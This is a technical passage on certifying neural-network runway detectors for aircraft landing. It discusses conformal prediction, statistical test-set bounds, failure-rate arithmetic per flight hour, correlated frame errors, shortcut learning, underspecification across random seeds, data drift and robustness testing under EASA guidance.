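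Durand and colleagues used simulation to estimate how often their runway detector would fail. Their software chooses the simulated landing approaches that should reveal most about where the detector starts to fail. It then fits a simple model of the detector's failures across the ODD, and estimates the overall failure rate from that model and how common each glide angle and distance is. This needs far fewer images than random sampling. However, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the simulator and the fitted model, whereas a test-set bound depends on neither.

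### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, engineers widen the detector's answers until they are right often enough. For example, if the manufacturer wants the detector's box to contain the whole runway in 99% of images, engineers enlarge the boxes until they meet that target.

1. Set aside 999 labelled images, called the calibration set, that played no part in training.
2. For each one, measure how many pixels the box would have to grow on every side to contain the true runway.
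3. Sort these 999 numbers from smallest to largest and take the 990th. Suppose it is 12.
4. In service, enlarge every box by 12 pixels on each side.

The proof relies only on ranking. If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, the growth it needs is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. That growth therefore has at least a 990 in 1,000 chance of being no larger than the 990th number. The argument does not depend on how the network works or how good it is, so a poor detector gets the same guarantee, although it needs bigger boxes.

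Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied the method to aircraft landing in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. They adapted two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors, to find runways in aerial images, and used conformal prediction to attach a chosen level of risk to each predicted bounding box. They also proposed a version of average precision that accounts for the conformal guarantee, since the usual score does not show whether a box meets it.

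Engineers designing the rest of the landing system can use this kind of guarantee, because it gives them a region and a stated chance that the runway lies inside it. But the region can be inconveniently large. With the camera in the earlier example, twelve extra pixels on each side would extend the box by about 17 m to the left and right at a distance of 5 km, compared with less than 2 m at 500 m. The manufacturer could calibrate each range of distances separately, but would then need a calibration set for each.

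The 99% is an average over images and over possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 999 images, the true figure will usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of 99%. The failures may be concentrated in one condition. If haze affects 1% of approaches, the boxes could miss the runway in every hazy image and still meet the target. A guarantee above 99.9% needs more than 999 images, unless the box is infinitely large. If the detector finds no runway, there is no box to enlarge, so the manufacturer has to limit missed runways in some other way.

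### The bound a certification case can use

For a network as large as the runway detector, the test-set bound is the only one that can currently support a certification case. It gives limits well below 1% with a large but imaginable number of images, and it needs no theory of why training works. It also applies to a single frozen network, so the manufacturer can calculate it directly for the inference model.

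Under EASA's plan, the manufacturer predicts a bound (LM-04) and then checks it against the test set (LM-14). If the bound itself comes from the test set, the second step is no longer an independent check. The manufacturer can still commit in advance to the number of images, the definition of an error and the confidence level, which prevents it from choosing the most favourable ones afterwards. A complexity bound would add independent evidence, and EASA leaves open the possibility that tighter bounds will make this practical.

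All the bounds used for runway images rest on two assumptions, which Gerchinovitz sets out in *Fondements théoriques du deep learning*. The examples must be independent draws from one probability distribution, and the finished model must be used on data from that same distribution. Conformal prediction only needs the order of the images not to matter, which is slightly weaker than independence, but frames from a handful of landings don't satisfy either condition.

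For video, the error bound depends heavily on whether the frames are independent. If a detector made no errors on 3,488 independent images, the number in Durand and colleagues' test set, its error rate would be below 0.2% with 99.9% confidence. But their images came from only nine flights. If all the frames within each flight succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to nine independent trials, and nine successes would show only that the failure rate is below 54%, at the same confidence. The correct bound lies somewhere between these two figures, but the formula can't be used to find it. Keeping each landing in a single data set doesn't solve this problem, because the test frames still resemble each other.

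The assumption holds even less well in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, because the system's own actions affect what it sees next. EASA (2026) proposes adding this technique to its guidance in Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August.

The second assumption fails when conditions in service differ from those in the data. Even when it holds, the bound limits only the average error rate across all conditions. Suppose a low sun over a wet runway occurs in one image in a thousand, and the detector made no errors on 100,000 independent images. The overall limit is 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, but the error rate in that one condition could still be almost 7%. The test set would contain only about 100 such images, and 100 successes cannot rule out an error rate much below 7%.

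The derivation of the test-set bound doesn't use the network's weights, layers or training, so the bound would apply equally well to a table of stored answers. Suppose one detector finds runways by their edges and another by the approach lights in front of them. If both make no errors on the same 100,000 images, both get the limit of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, even though only the second needs the lights to be on.

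## How rare a failure can the statistical evidence rule out?

A test-set bound is an upper limit on the share of images a detector gets wrong, but safety rules limit failures per flight hour. Converting one into the other requires some arithmetic and one large assumption. A useful starting point is how much testing any system, with or without a neural network, would need to demonstrate the rates in the rules.

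### Hours of testing without a failure

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. It then has a probability of e^(−λt) of getting through t hours without a failure. For 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than λ, the test has to be long enough that a worse system would probably have failed, so the manufacturer sets this probability to 0.05. The result is

t = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3/λ

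The last column of the table assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Failure condition | Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

These are the best cases, because a single failure during the test raises the required amount of testing from about 3/λ to 4.7/λ, and a change to the software strictly means starting the test again.

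The runway detector works only at the end of a flight, but this doesn't make the test much easier because the rules average the risk over the whole flight. If each flight lasts an hour and ends in one approach, the manufacturer would need three billion approaches to support the figure for catastrophic failures.

Two papers from 1993 turned this arithmetic into a general argument about software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined three ways to demonstrate failure rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour. The first is to test the finished program, which takes too long. The second is to track how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults and extrapolate, which extends the trend far beyond the data. The third is to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure rates, which is valid only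 if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers would have to check this by observing joint failures, which are too rare to observe.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what an assessor should believe after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the assessor began with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the system survives another t hours is

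t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a thousand failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of surviving the next thousand, and about one chance in a million of surviving the next billion. An assessor can be more confident only by starting with a strong belief in the system. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of such a belief, including experience with similar products and mathematical proof, and judged none of them strong enough to justify a figure like 10⁻⁹. Both papers were about programs people wrote by hand.

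A manufacturer could run the tests in a simulator, faster than real time, but the result would be a failure rate for simulated runways. The computing is feasible. At 70 metres per second, the detector's 4.5 km of approach takes about 64 seconds, or 640 images at ten a second. Three billion approaches make about 1.9 trillion images, which a thousand processors could get through in roughly three weeks if each handled a thousand images a second. To extend a claim of 10⁻⁹ to real runways, the manufacturer would have to know that real approaches almost never contain something that defeats the detector and is missing from the simulator, and it would need real flights to learn that.

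### From wrong images to flight hours

In the earlier example, a detector that made no errors on 100,000 independent images had an error rate of at most 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ per image, with 99.9% confidence. At ten images a second it processes 36,000 images an hour, and

36,000 × 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 2.5

The perfect test result therefore cannot rule out that the network gets two or three images wrong in every hour of operation. Lowering the confidence level to 95% reduces this only to about one. If every wrong image counted as a catastrophic failure, the manufacturer would need about 250 trillion independent test images to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at the original confidence level.

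But one wrong image needn't matter. A tenth of a second later the camera takes another, and the aircraft has barely moved. Suppose the landing system ignores brief errors and follows a false position only if ten images in a row are wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that any particular ten are all wrong is

(6.9 × 10⁻⁵)¹⁰ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴²

or about 10⁻³⁷ per hour. This would beat the strictest requirement by a factor of more than 10²⁸. Under the same assumption, even four wrong images in a row would be rare enough. Engineers should be suspicious of a calculation that turns 100,000 photographs into a number like this.

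All the improvement comes from multiplying the error probabilities of successive images, which is valid only if an error on one image doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. If each wrong image instead has a fixed chance c of being followed by another, runs of ten or more wrong images begin at a rate of about 2.5 × (1 − c) × c⁹ per hour.

| Chance that a wrong image is followed by another | Runs of ten or more, per hour |
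|---|---|
| 0.007% (independent errors) | About 10⁻³⁷ |
| 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50% | 0.002 |
| 90% | 0.1 |

All four rows are consistent with the same test result. c would have to be below about 9% to meet 10⁻⁹, but a value near 90% seems at least as plausible for consecutive images of the same runway in the same haze. Even this model probably understates the risk, because the chance of another error is likely to rise as a run of errors gets longer.

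The test set can't be used to determine which row is right. The network made no errors on it, so there were no pairs of errors to examine. The test images were also independent, as the bound requires, but the question is about consecutive images. Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying the failure rates of separate programs also applies to multiplying those of separate frames.

We can bound how often runs of wrong images occur without assuming that the errors are independent. An approach of 640 images contains at most 640 × 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.044 wrong images on average. If more than 0.44% of approaches had ten wrong images each, those approaches alone would push the average above 0.044. So at most one approach in about 230 can contain a run of ten wrong images. This is a respectable result for 100,000 images, but Durand and colleagues allowed their level C detector to fail in only one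 approach in 10,000.

A manufacturer can do better by testing whole approaches and counting each as one success or failure, so that correlation within an approach does not matter. If the approaches are independent of one another, about 30,000 without a failure would support a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Twenty aircraft landing four times a day could fly that many in just over a year.

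### Filtering and errors that come in groups

Real landing systems use filters rather than simply counting wrong images. A filter combines each new measurement with earlier ones and with a prediction of how the aircraft is moving. In the safety assessment in CoDANN II, Cima and colleagues treat the network as an imperfect sensor, limit it to single images, and leave anything that depends on time, such as filtering, to conventional software.

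Most filters work on the assumption that a sensor's errors average zero, have a known typical size, and are uncorrelated over time. The Kalman filter, a standard method of tracking moving objects, does not need the errors to follow a bell curve, though it works best if they do.

Learning assurance establishes none of these assumptions directly. A generalisation bound can show that the average size of the error is small, but not that errors to the left and right cancel out. Cima and colleagues propose that engineers test statistically whether the average error is zero. If the test reveals a systematic error, the engineers should correct the training data, or identify the conditions in which the error occurs and deal with those separately.

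They describe two kinds of error, which differ in how correlated errors are between consecutive frames. The first is an isolated quirk of the network, where changing a single pixel might be enough to restore the right answer. Because the next frame always differs slightly, the network should be no more likely than usual to fail on it. The second occurs where training images were scarce or the task is harder. There the network is more likely to fail on the next frame too, which produces long sequences of errors.

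Averaging measurements over several frames reduces error less when the errors are correlated. Suppose each measurement of the runway's sideways position is typically 3 m out. If the errors are independent, averaging ten frames reduces this to 3/√10, or about 0.9 m. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, the average is still about 2.2 m out. If haze shifts every measurement 50 m to the left, the average is also shifted 50 m to the left, and a pilot may find the error harder to spot because the average fluctuates less than the individual measurements.

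Cima and colleagues want engineers to look for the second kind by measuring average errors separately in different parts of the operating domain. This is the right check, but it can find a weak region only if someone has thought to measure that region separately and has enough images from it.

Filters also often use the network's confidence estimate to weight each measurement. If a network reports 70% confidence on many images, it should be wrong on about 30% of them. Cima and colleagues note that modern networks often fail this test. Engineers then have to rescale the confidence figures on separate data, but the rescaled figures are reliable only for images like those data.

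The report's example is a network that warns pilots of other aircraft. If the system fails and alerts the crew to the failure, the analysis classes the failure as minor. If it fails without alerting them while another aircraft is on a threatening course, the analysis classes the failure as hazardous. The analysis assumes that pilots stay as alert as they would be without the system, which is optimistic because they may become less watchful after seeing it work for months. The public version omits the detailed analysis of tracking because it is confidential, so outsiders can't check how the project worked out failures of the whole function from errors on images.

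### Nobody tests ordinary software to 10⁻⁹ either

The strongest objection to this arithmetic is that if approval required three billion hours of testing, no aircraft with software in its flight controls would be flying. EASA acknowledges that the reliability of ordinary software is "not quantified per se", and assessors trust the development process instead.

On this view, it is unfair to demand a failure probability for a neural network when nobody demands one for a conventional program. If a disciplined process can justify confidence in a program, a disciplined process for data and training might justify confidence in a network.

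The reply is right about testing, but it is weak on what "confidence" refers to. A program with no faults never fails, so a development process that is likely to produce such a program can support a much stronger claim than any test could. The analogy with networks works only if the process for developing them can support a similar belief.

### The probability that a program has no faults

Strigini and Povyakalo made this reasoning precise in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013). Let p₀ be the assessor's probability, before any testing, that the program contains no fault that could cause the failure in question. If it does contain one, it fails at some unknown rate λ. After n failure-free hours, the probability that it survives another N is

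(p₀ + (1 − p₀)e^(−λ(n+N))) / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)e^(−λn))

Nobody knows λ, and an optimistic guess would inflate the result, so the assessor uses the λ that makes the result smallest. This is called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend and assumes the worst about everything else.

Suppose p₀ is 0.9. After any failure-free period, the program has at least a 97.4% chance of surviving another period of the same length, whereas Littlewood and Strigini's assessor with no prior opinion would give it 50%. For a period ten times as long, the program's chance is at least 92.7%, and that assessor would give it 9%. The program's chance never falls below 90%, however long the fleet flies, because there is at least a 90% chance that it has no faults and so never fails.

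Testing adds almost nothing to the support for the most ambitious claims, though. If p₀ is 0.9, the assessor is already 90% confident that the rate is no worse than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and a million failure-free hours raise this only to 90.01%. The formula is useful because it shows how much of the confidence comes from the development process, which in this case is nearly all of it.

*Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies the theory more modestly. An operator starts with a few vehicles, for which the existing evidence is sufficient, and each period without an accident supports a somewhat larger operation in the next. This formalises what cautious operators already do, but it justifies confidence only in the near future, not over the life of a fleet.

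A value for p₀ is hard to justify, but a track record is one possible source. If about 300 earlier programs from the same process had all turned out to be free of dangerous faults, an assessor could be 95% confident that the process leaves such a fault in fewer than 1% of programs. This approach would require long service records and a convincing argument that the new program resembles the old ones. Aviation has at least some of this evidence for conventional software.

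### A detector that certainly makes mistakes

If a fault in the runway detector is anything that makes the network misplace a runway in an image, a single wrong image reduces p₀ to zero, because a network without faults would never make that error. With the worst-case λ, the guaranteed chance of survival is then zero too. A clean test set wouldn't help much, because the requirements specify how often the detector may be wrong, and nobody who writes such a requirement believes that the true rate is zero.

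The manufacturer can define failure more narrowly, for example as reporting a false position for a whole second without warning the crew. Isolated errors then don't count as failures, and p₀ could in principle be positive. But the manufacturer would need a reason to believe that the network's errors never last a second anywhere in the ODD. For ordinary software, reviewers can look for the faulty branch and confirm that it isn't there. Learning assurance provides a controlled process and a low average error rate, but neither rules out long runs of the kinds of error that the network already makes one at a time.

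A third option is to replace "no faults" with "a failure rate so low that it hardly matters". Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied a version of this idea to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They found that prior knowledge could help substantially if the vehicle's design justifies strong expectations of safety before road tests begin.

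The same method works for aircraft. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the constituent's failure rate is at most a tenth of the permitted rate λ, and wants 95% confidence that it is within λ. In the worst case, the rate is either exactly λ/10 or just above λ. The failure-free hours have to raise the odds from 9 to 1 up to 19 to 1, which gives

t = ln(19/9) / (0.9λ) ≈ 0.83/λ

The assessor therefore needs about 0.83/λ hours instead of 3/λ, or about 8 million hours instead of 30 million for a hazardous failure. But the assessor must already be 90% confident of a rate of 10⁻⁸ before the test starts, and the statistical evidence for a camera network falls far short of supporting that confidence.

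So the mathematics also applies to a network, but nothing yet justifies the number it needs as an input. A long record of networks that went through the same process and operated without dangerous failures would help, as would a proof about some part of the network's behaviour. Until then, the charge of a double standard is partly right. A network shouldn't have to pass a test that no program could pass, but its developers do have to offer something in place of the readable design that justifies trust in ordinary software.

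Unlike a conventional program, an AI/ML constituent needs performance metrics under EASA's guidance that yield an empirical probability for each failure mode that matters to the safety assessment. EASA also wants uncertainty in these probabilities treated conservatively, as it already does for components with imprecise failure data. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, the statistical evidence cannot show that the probability is low enough.

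### Where EASA draws the line

EASA initially excludes items at levels A and B, partly because means of compliance are missing and partly because it has limited experience of its own guidance in operation. EASA does not mention test hours, but its limit matches the one that calculating the required hours would suggest, since a fleet can collect 300,000 hours in a year but not 30 million. EASA says it will revisit the limit with experience.

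The restriction affects ordinary functions. CoDANN II's traffic detector only gives advice, but its silent failure near another aircraft is hazardous, which would normally require level B. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, accept the restriction, which they see as reflecting a consensus that the technology needs a better track record first.

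The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) sets the same ceiling for aircraft as EASA's Issue 2. Air traffic systems use a separate scale, and there the draft goes slightly further by allowing software assurance level 2, which EASA excludes.

EASA's formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed in November 2025. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article, EASA describes the proposal as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems". This suggests a ceiling, but EASA doesn't specify there whether it still lies between B and C.

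It is less clear whether the draft of Issue 3, published in June 2026, keeps the restriction on levels A and B. The announcement by EASA (2026) stresses new techniques and more autonomous systems but does not mention these levels. Neither does the paper that EASA (2026) prepared for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, which states that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". These omissions are weak evidence, but EASA would probably have mentioned lifting its best-known restriction.

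*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the draft, reports that, as an exception, an EASA board could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The board could not do this for the most catastrophic failures or go below a set floor. If the post is accurate and the exclusion stays, a network whose failure would be hazardous might qualify at level C instead of B. The board would be judging that the benefits outweigh the risk, and its decision would add no evidence about rare failures.

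According to the same post, the draft also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather data. A runway detector could record its answers on every landing while the crew used other guidance. The fleet of 100 aircraft would still need a century of these flights to demonstrate the hazardous rate. But a year or two would give engineers thousands of complete approaches, from which they could see whether the detector's errors occur one at a time or in runs.

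## Which defects can pass every learning-assurance check?

A runway detector could be unfit to fly even if its manufacturer stays within EASA's limits and meets every objective. Suppose experts have reviewed the ODD, the images match it, the training records are complete, and the detector has done well on test images that no developer saw. These checks cover how the developers built the network and how it performed on images that someone chose, but its correct answers may depend on something that will be different on another day.

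### Cues that accompany the right answer

Training reduces a network's error on the training images by using any pattern that helps. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a network that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. If nearly all the waterbirds in the training images have water behind them, the network can score well by using the background, but it will then do poorly on a landbird in front of a lake. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut, or a spurious correlation.

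Test images collected in the same way contain the same coincidence, so they won't reveal the problem and may even hide it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a simple class of models, that relying on a coincidental cue can improve performance on data from the same source. Developers who choose the best-scoring of several networks may therefore choose the one that relies most on the cue.

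Zech, Badgeley and colleagues measured this effect in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

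A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on Mount Sinai patients alone (0.805) and on NIH patients alone (0.733) than on the two groups together, which would be unexpected if it were looking only for signs of pneumonia. The network probably used the hospital as a clue, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at their X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861.

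A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly pneumonia coincided with hospital system. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two systems, and kept the overall share with pneumonia at 5%.

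| Share with pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new patients from the same hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The ordinary test result improved as the coincidence became stronger, but the result at Indiana did not. The apparent decline at Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of its 3,807 images showed pneumonia. Performance also doesn't always fall at a new hospital, since networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai images alone did about as well at Indiana as on images from the hospital that supplied their training data.

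Building a network for a single hospital might not solve the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, one of which stored images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand, so any ODD they had written would probably have omitted the make of scanner.

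Runway detectors can fail in a similar way. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) trained eleven detectors with the same design and settings on images from different sources. Half of the airports appeared only in training images and the other half only in test images. The detector trained on images from X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on X-Plane images of new airports but poorly on images from the other four sources. A manufacturer that had only X-Plane images could have correctly separated its training and test airports and still received a reassuring test result.

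Bougacha and colleagues suspect that the detector had overfitted to X-Plane's three-dimensional runway models and textures, but they did not isolate a particular cue. All the images in the comparison were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how any of the detectors would perform on a real approach.

A good way for learning assurance to address this kind of shortcut is to collect images from several sources and test on a source left out of training. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score, and detectors trained on four came closer to it than those trained on one. But this works only if the cue behind the shortcut varies between sources. If the approach lights in front of the runway are on in every image, testing on a left-out source won't reveal that a detector depends on the lights, whichever source is left out.

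In a medical example from Zech and colleagues, many of the NIH patients with a collapsed lung already have the chest tube that treats it, so a network could learn to look for tubes. Because hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the network might do well at every hospital but miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient who has just arrived.

A detector can reasonably use the approach lights, since pilots use them too, but relying on them is a defect if the detector also has to work when the lights are off. An engineer who thinks of this can collect images with the lights off to confirm the problem or rule it out.

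### Networks with equal scores

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that training the same network again often produces a different fault, which suggests that a coincidence in the data is not always to blame. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on the test data, because nothing in the data then determines which one the developers get.

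Their simplest example is an epidemic. At the start, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. The two models fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts about 4.5%. A fitting program will return one or the other depending on where it starts.

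Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this, and training starts them at random values. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image network, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting values and other chance events in training. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network that had already learned from a huge collection of photographs. They tested every copy on ordinary photographs and on strongly, artificially corrupted versions. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

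| Test images | 50 smaller networks | 30 larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, the smaller networks' scores varied about 24 times as much, and a network's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict how well it would do. Even on ordinary photographs, two of the smaller networks gave different answers for 16% of the images. They made about the same number of mistakes, but often on different images.

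A test with medical images is closer to what might happen on an aircraft. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training. They performed similarly on images from camera types in the training data, but their performance varied more on images from a new type. The result rests on only 287 images, but chance would not easily explain the difference in variation.

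The seed can also affect whether a network learns a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 language models to judge how similar two sentences are. All had similar accuracy, but some linked professions with gender much more strongly than others.

Readable models can have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each a weighted sum. Because many variants occur together, the models could use different ones and still perform about equally well on British patients. Their performance on non-British patients varied much more and was only weakly related to their performance on British patients.

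None of these systems was made for an aircraft, but Durand and colleagues also started with a network trained on everyday photographs and adapted it to runways. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector for each combination of image sources, so their comparison can't show how much the results would have changed with another random seed.

Objective LM-11 in EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers the stability of the learning algorithm, addresses this problem most directly. EASA lists random initialisation as a possible source of instability, so a manufacturer could train its detector several times and compare the results. But if it compares them only on the ordinary test set, the detectors will look equivalent, as the 50 image networks did.

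The manufacturer therefore needs stress tests, which examine behaviour that an average score can hide. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds. One measures performance separately for different groups of images, such as wet and dry runways. Another uses images that differ from the training data in a known way, such as those from a new camera. The third changes something in an image that shouldn't affect the answer and checks whether the answer changes. For the runway detector, this could mean comparing its answers for two images of the same approach, one with the lights on and one with them off.

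Simulators make this last kind of test practical. Bougacha and colleagues' software can generate the same aircraft position in all five image sources. Some simulators also let engineers control the weather and light, but the manufacturer still has to decide what to change.

### Changes after approval

A detector can be safe when it is approved and become unsafe later. An airport may install a new type of approach light, or a workshop may replace a camera with a newer model. Both are examples of data drift, a change in the inputs. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, for example when an airport converts an old runway into a taxiway.

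Performance can decline noticeably even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a network for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original test data, collected up to February 2021, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which ran to January 2022. The two collection periods overlap, so the passage of time is only one possible explanation. The original split into training and test data may also have favored the network by chance, a possibility the researchers examined by redrawing the training set 200 times.

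Learning assurance therefore involves continuing to collect evidence once a system is in service. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes drift monitoring, which compares the system's inputs and outputs in operation with a baseline from training. If they differ too much from the baseline, the safety assessors have to reconsider whether the original case still holds. The paper also finds that practical guidance for this phase remains vague, or leaves the process to developers and operators.

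Counting failures is a slow way to detect a change. Suppose a detector fails in one approach in 10,000, and a new type of light raises this to one in 1,000. Twenty aircraft that each land four times a day make 3,000 approaches in just over five weeks. In that time there is an 80% chance of at least two failures, compared with about 4% if nothing had changed. Two failures would therefore be a strong warning, but it would come only after they had happened, and the fleet would have three failures on average in those five weeks.

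Monitoring the inputs can be much faster, because every image provides information, even one the detector gets right. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, EASA's targets for monitoring in flight are the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. However, a change in the inputs may be harmless, and a harmful one may not show up in the properties that engineers chose to record. For example, an airport could move its threshold markings without changing the brightness or contrast of the images.

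When engineers find a problem, they usually have to replace the network. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), describes how developers can train a new fixed model offline on data gathered in service, then replace the old model with it. But if the training process is underspecified, the new model may fix the original problem and do worse than the old one in situations that were never a problem before.

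### Disturbed and unusual inputs

The remaining defect is overreaction to disturbances, which can occur on any flight. EASA separates stability, which concerns ordinary fluctuations such as sensor noise, from robustness, which concerns adverse conditions. Belkacem and colleagues note that ISO and IEC standards tend to use "robustness" for both.

Random noise is a mild test because its effects largely cancel out. Suppose a slight change to each of the 786,432 numbers in an image moves one of the detector's outputs up or down by the same tiny amount. If the directions are random, the output typically moves by about √786,432, or 887, times that amount. If haze or a dirty lens changes the whole image and the effects all go the same way, the output moves by 786,432 times that amount. A detector can therefore pass a noise test easily but react badly to a disturbance that changes each pixel no more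 than the noise did.

In the table above, the smaller networks averaged about 76% accuracy on ordinary photographs and 9% when the contrast changed. These corruptions were the strongest in the benchmark, so they are probably more severe than what a runway camera would normally encounter, but the accuracy on ordinary photographs gave no indication of such a decline.

Adversarial tests can also help improve a detector. When a test exposes a weakness, developers can add the image to the training data, but they must then verify the new network.

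A detector can score better on a test limited to the ODD and still perform worse just outside it. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways within the ODD's limits, and a second on those plus runways slightly beyond them, such as ones approached from too far to the side. The first found 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways beyond the limits, and the second found 7,808. But the first had the higher average precision on the test limited to the ODD, 0.70 compared with 0.63, because every detection beyond the limits counted as a false alarm. A manufacturer that chose by that score would have picked the detector more likely to miss the runway when the aircraft strayed off course.

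In MLEAP, Belkacem and colleagues examined three ways to check stability and robustness.

- *Statistical methods* measure performance on many disturbed images. They suit most of the properties that EASA asks about, but no sample can cover more than a tiny part of the possible inputs.
- *Formal methods* prove that a stated property holds for every input in some region. They give stronger guarantees, but large networks strain the available tools.
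- *Empirical methods*, such as field trials and expert review of outputs, are practical once the system is running. They provide less confidence, and Belkacem and colleagues suggest them for applications where failures do little harm.

They recommend combining these methods, and their experiments indicated that manufacturers can meet EASA's objectives on stability and robustness. Their main reservation is that engineers can verify most of these properties only locally, except in some networks with few inputs. A local result might show that no small change in brightness moves the detected corners in one image by more than two pixels, but it would not cover a different runway, or the same runway an hour later.

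Sensitivity to disturbances is therefore partly a problem of underspecification. In a simplified mathematical model, D'Amour and colleagues showed that a small shift in the inputs could triple one network's error and hardly affect another network that had the same error on unshifted inputs. A manufacturer that tested only one of them against that shift would learn little about the other.

### Two detectors with the same evidence

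Better data would expose many of these defects. Images from other sources revealed the X-Plane detector's weakness, and images from a third hospital system revealed the pneumonia network's. Engineers can find out whether a detector fails in fog or under a new kind of approach light by collecting images of those conditions and testing it on them.

Collecting more data is a less complete remedy for underspecification. Two runway detectors with the same design and training images but different random seeds could both make no errors on the same 100,000 independent test images and pass every other test in the plan. Their certification files would be identical apart from the seeds and the weights. Any argument based only on the data, the process and the results would support both detectors equally, so it couldn't be used to tell which one was unsafe if the other was safe.

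The test results do limit how much the two detectors can differ. Each has an error rate of at most 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ on images from the same source, and if both place a runway correctly, they agree about it to within the permitted error. They can therefore disagree on at most

2 × 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁴

of those images, or about one in 7,200, with 99.8% confidence. But the disagreements could all occur in the same rare condition. If a low sun over a wet runway appears in one image in a thousand, the detectors could disagree on almost 14% of those images. For images from a different source, such as a new camera, the test results set no limit at all.

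Repeated training gives some idea of how common bad detectors are. If a manufacturer trained 50 detectors with different seeds and all of them passed a stress test, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of detectors from the same process would fail that test. This is useful for judging the training process, but it is better to judge the detector that will fly by running the stress test on it directly.

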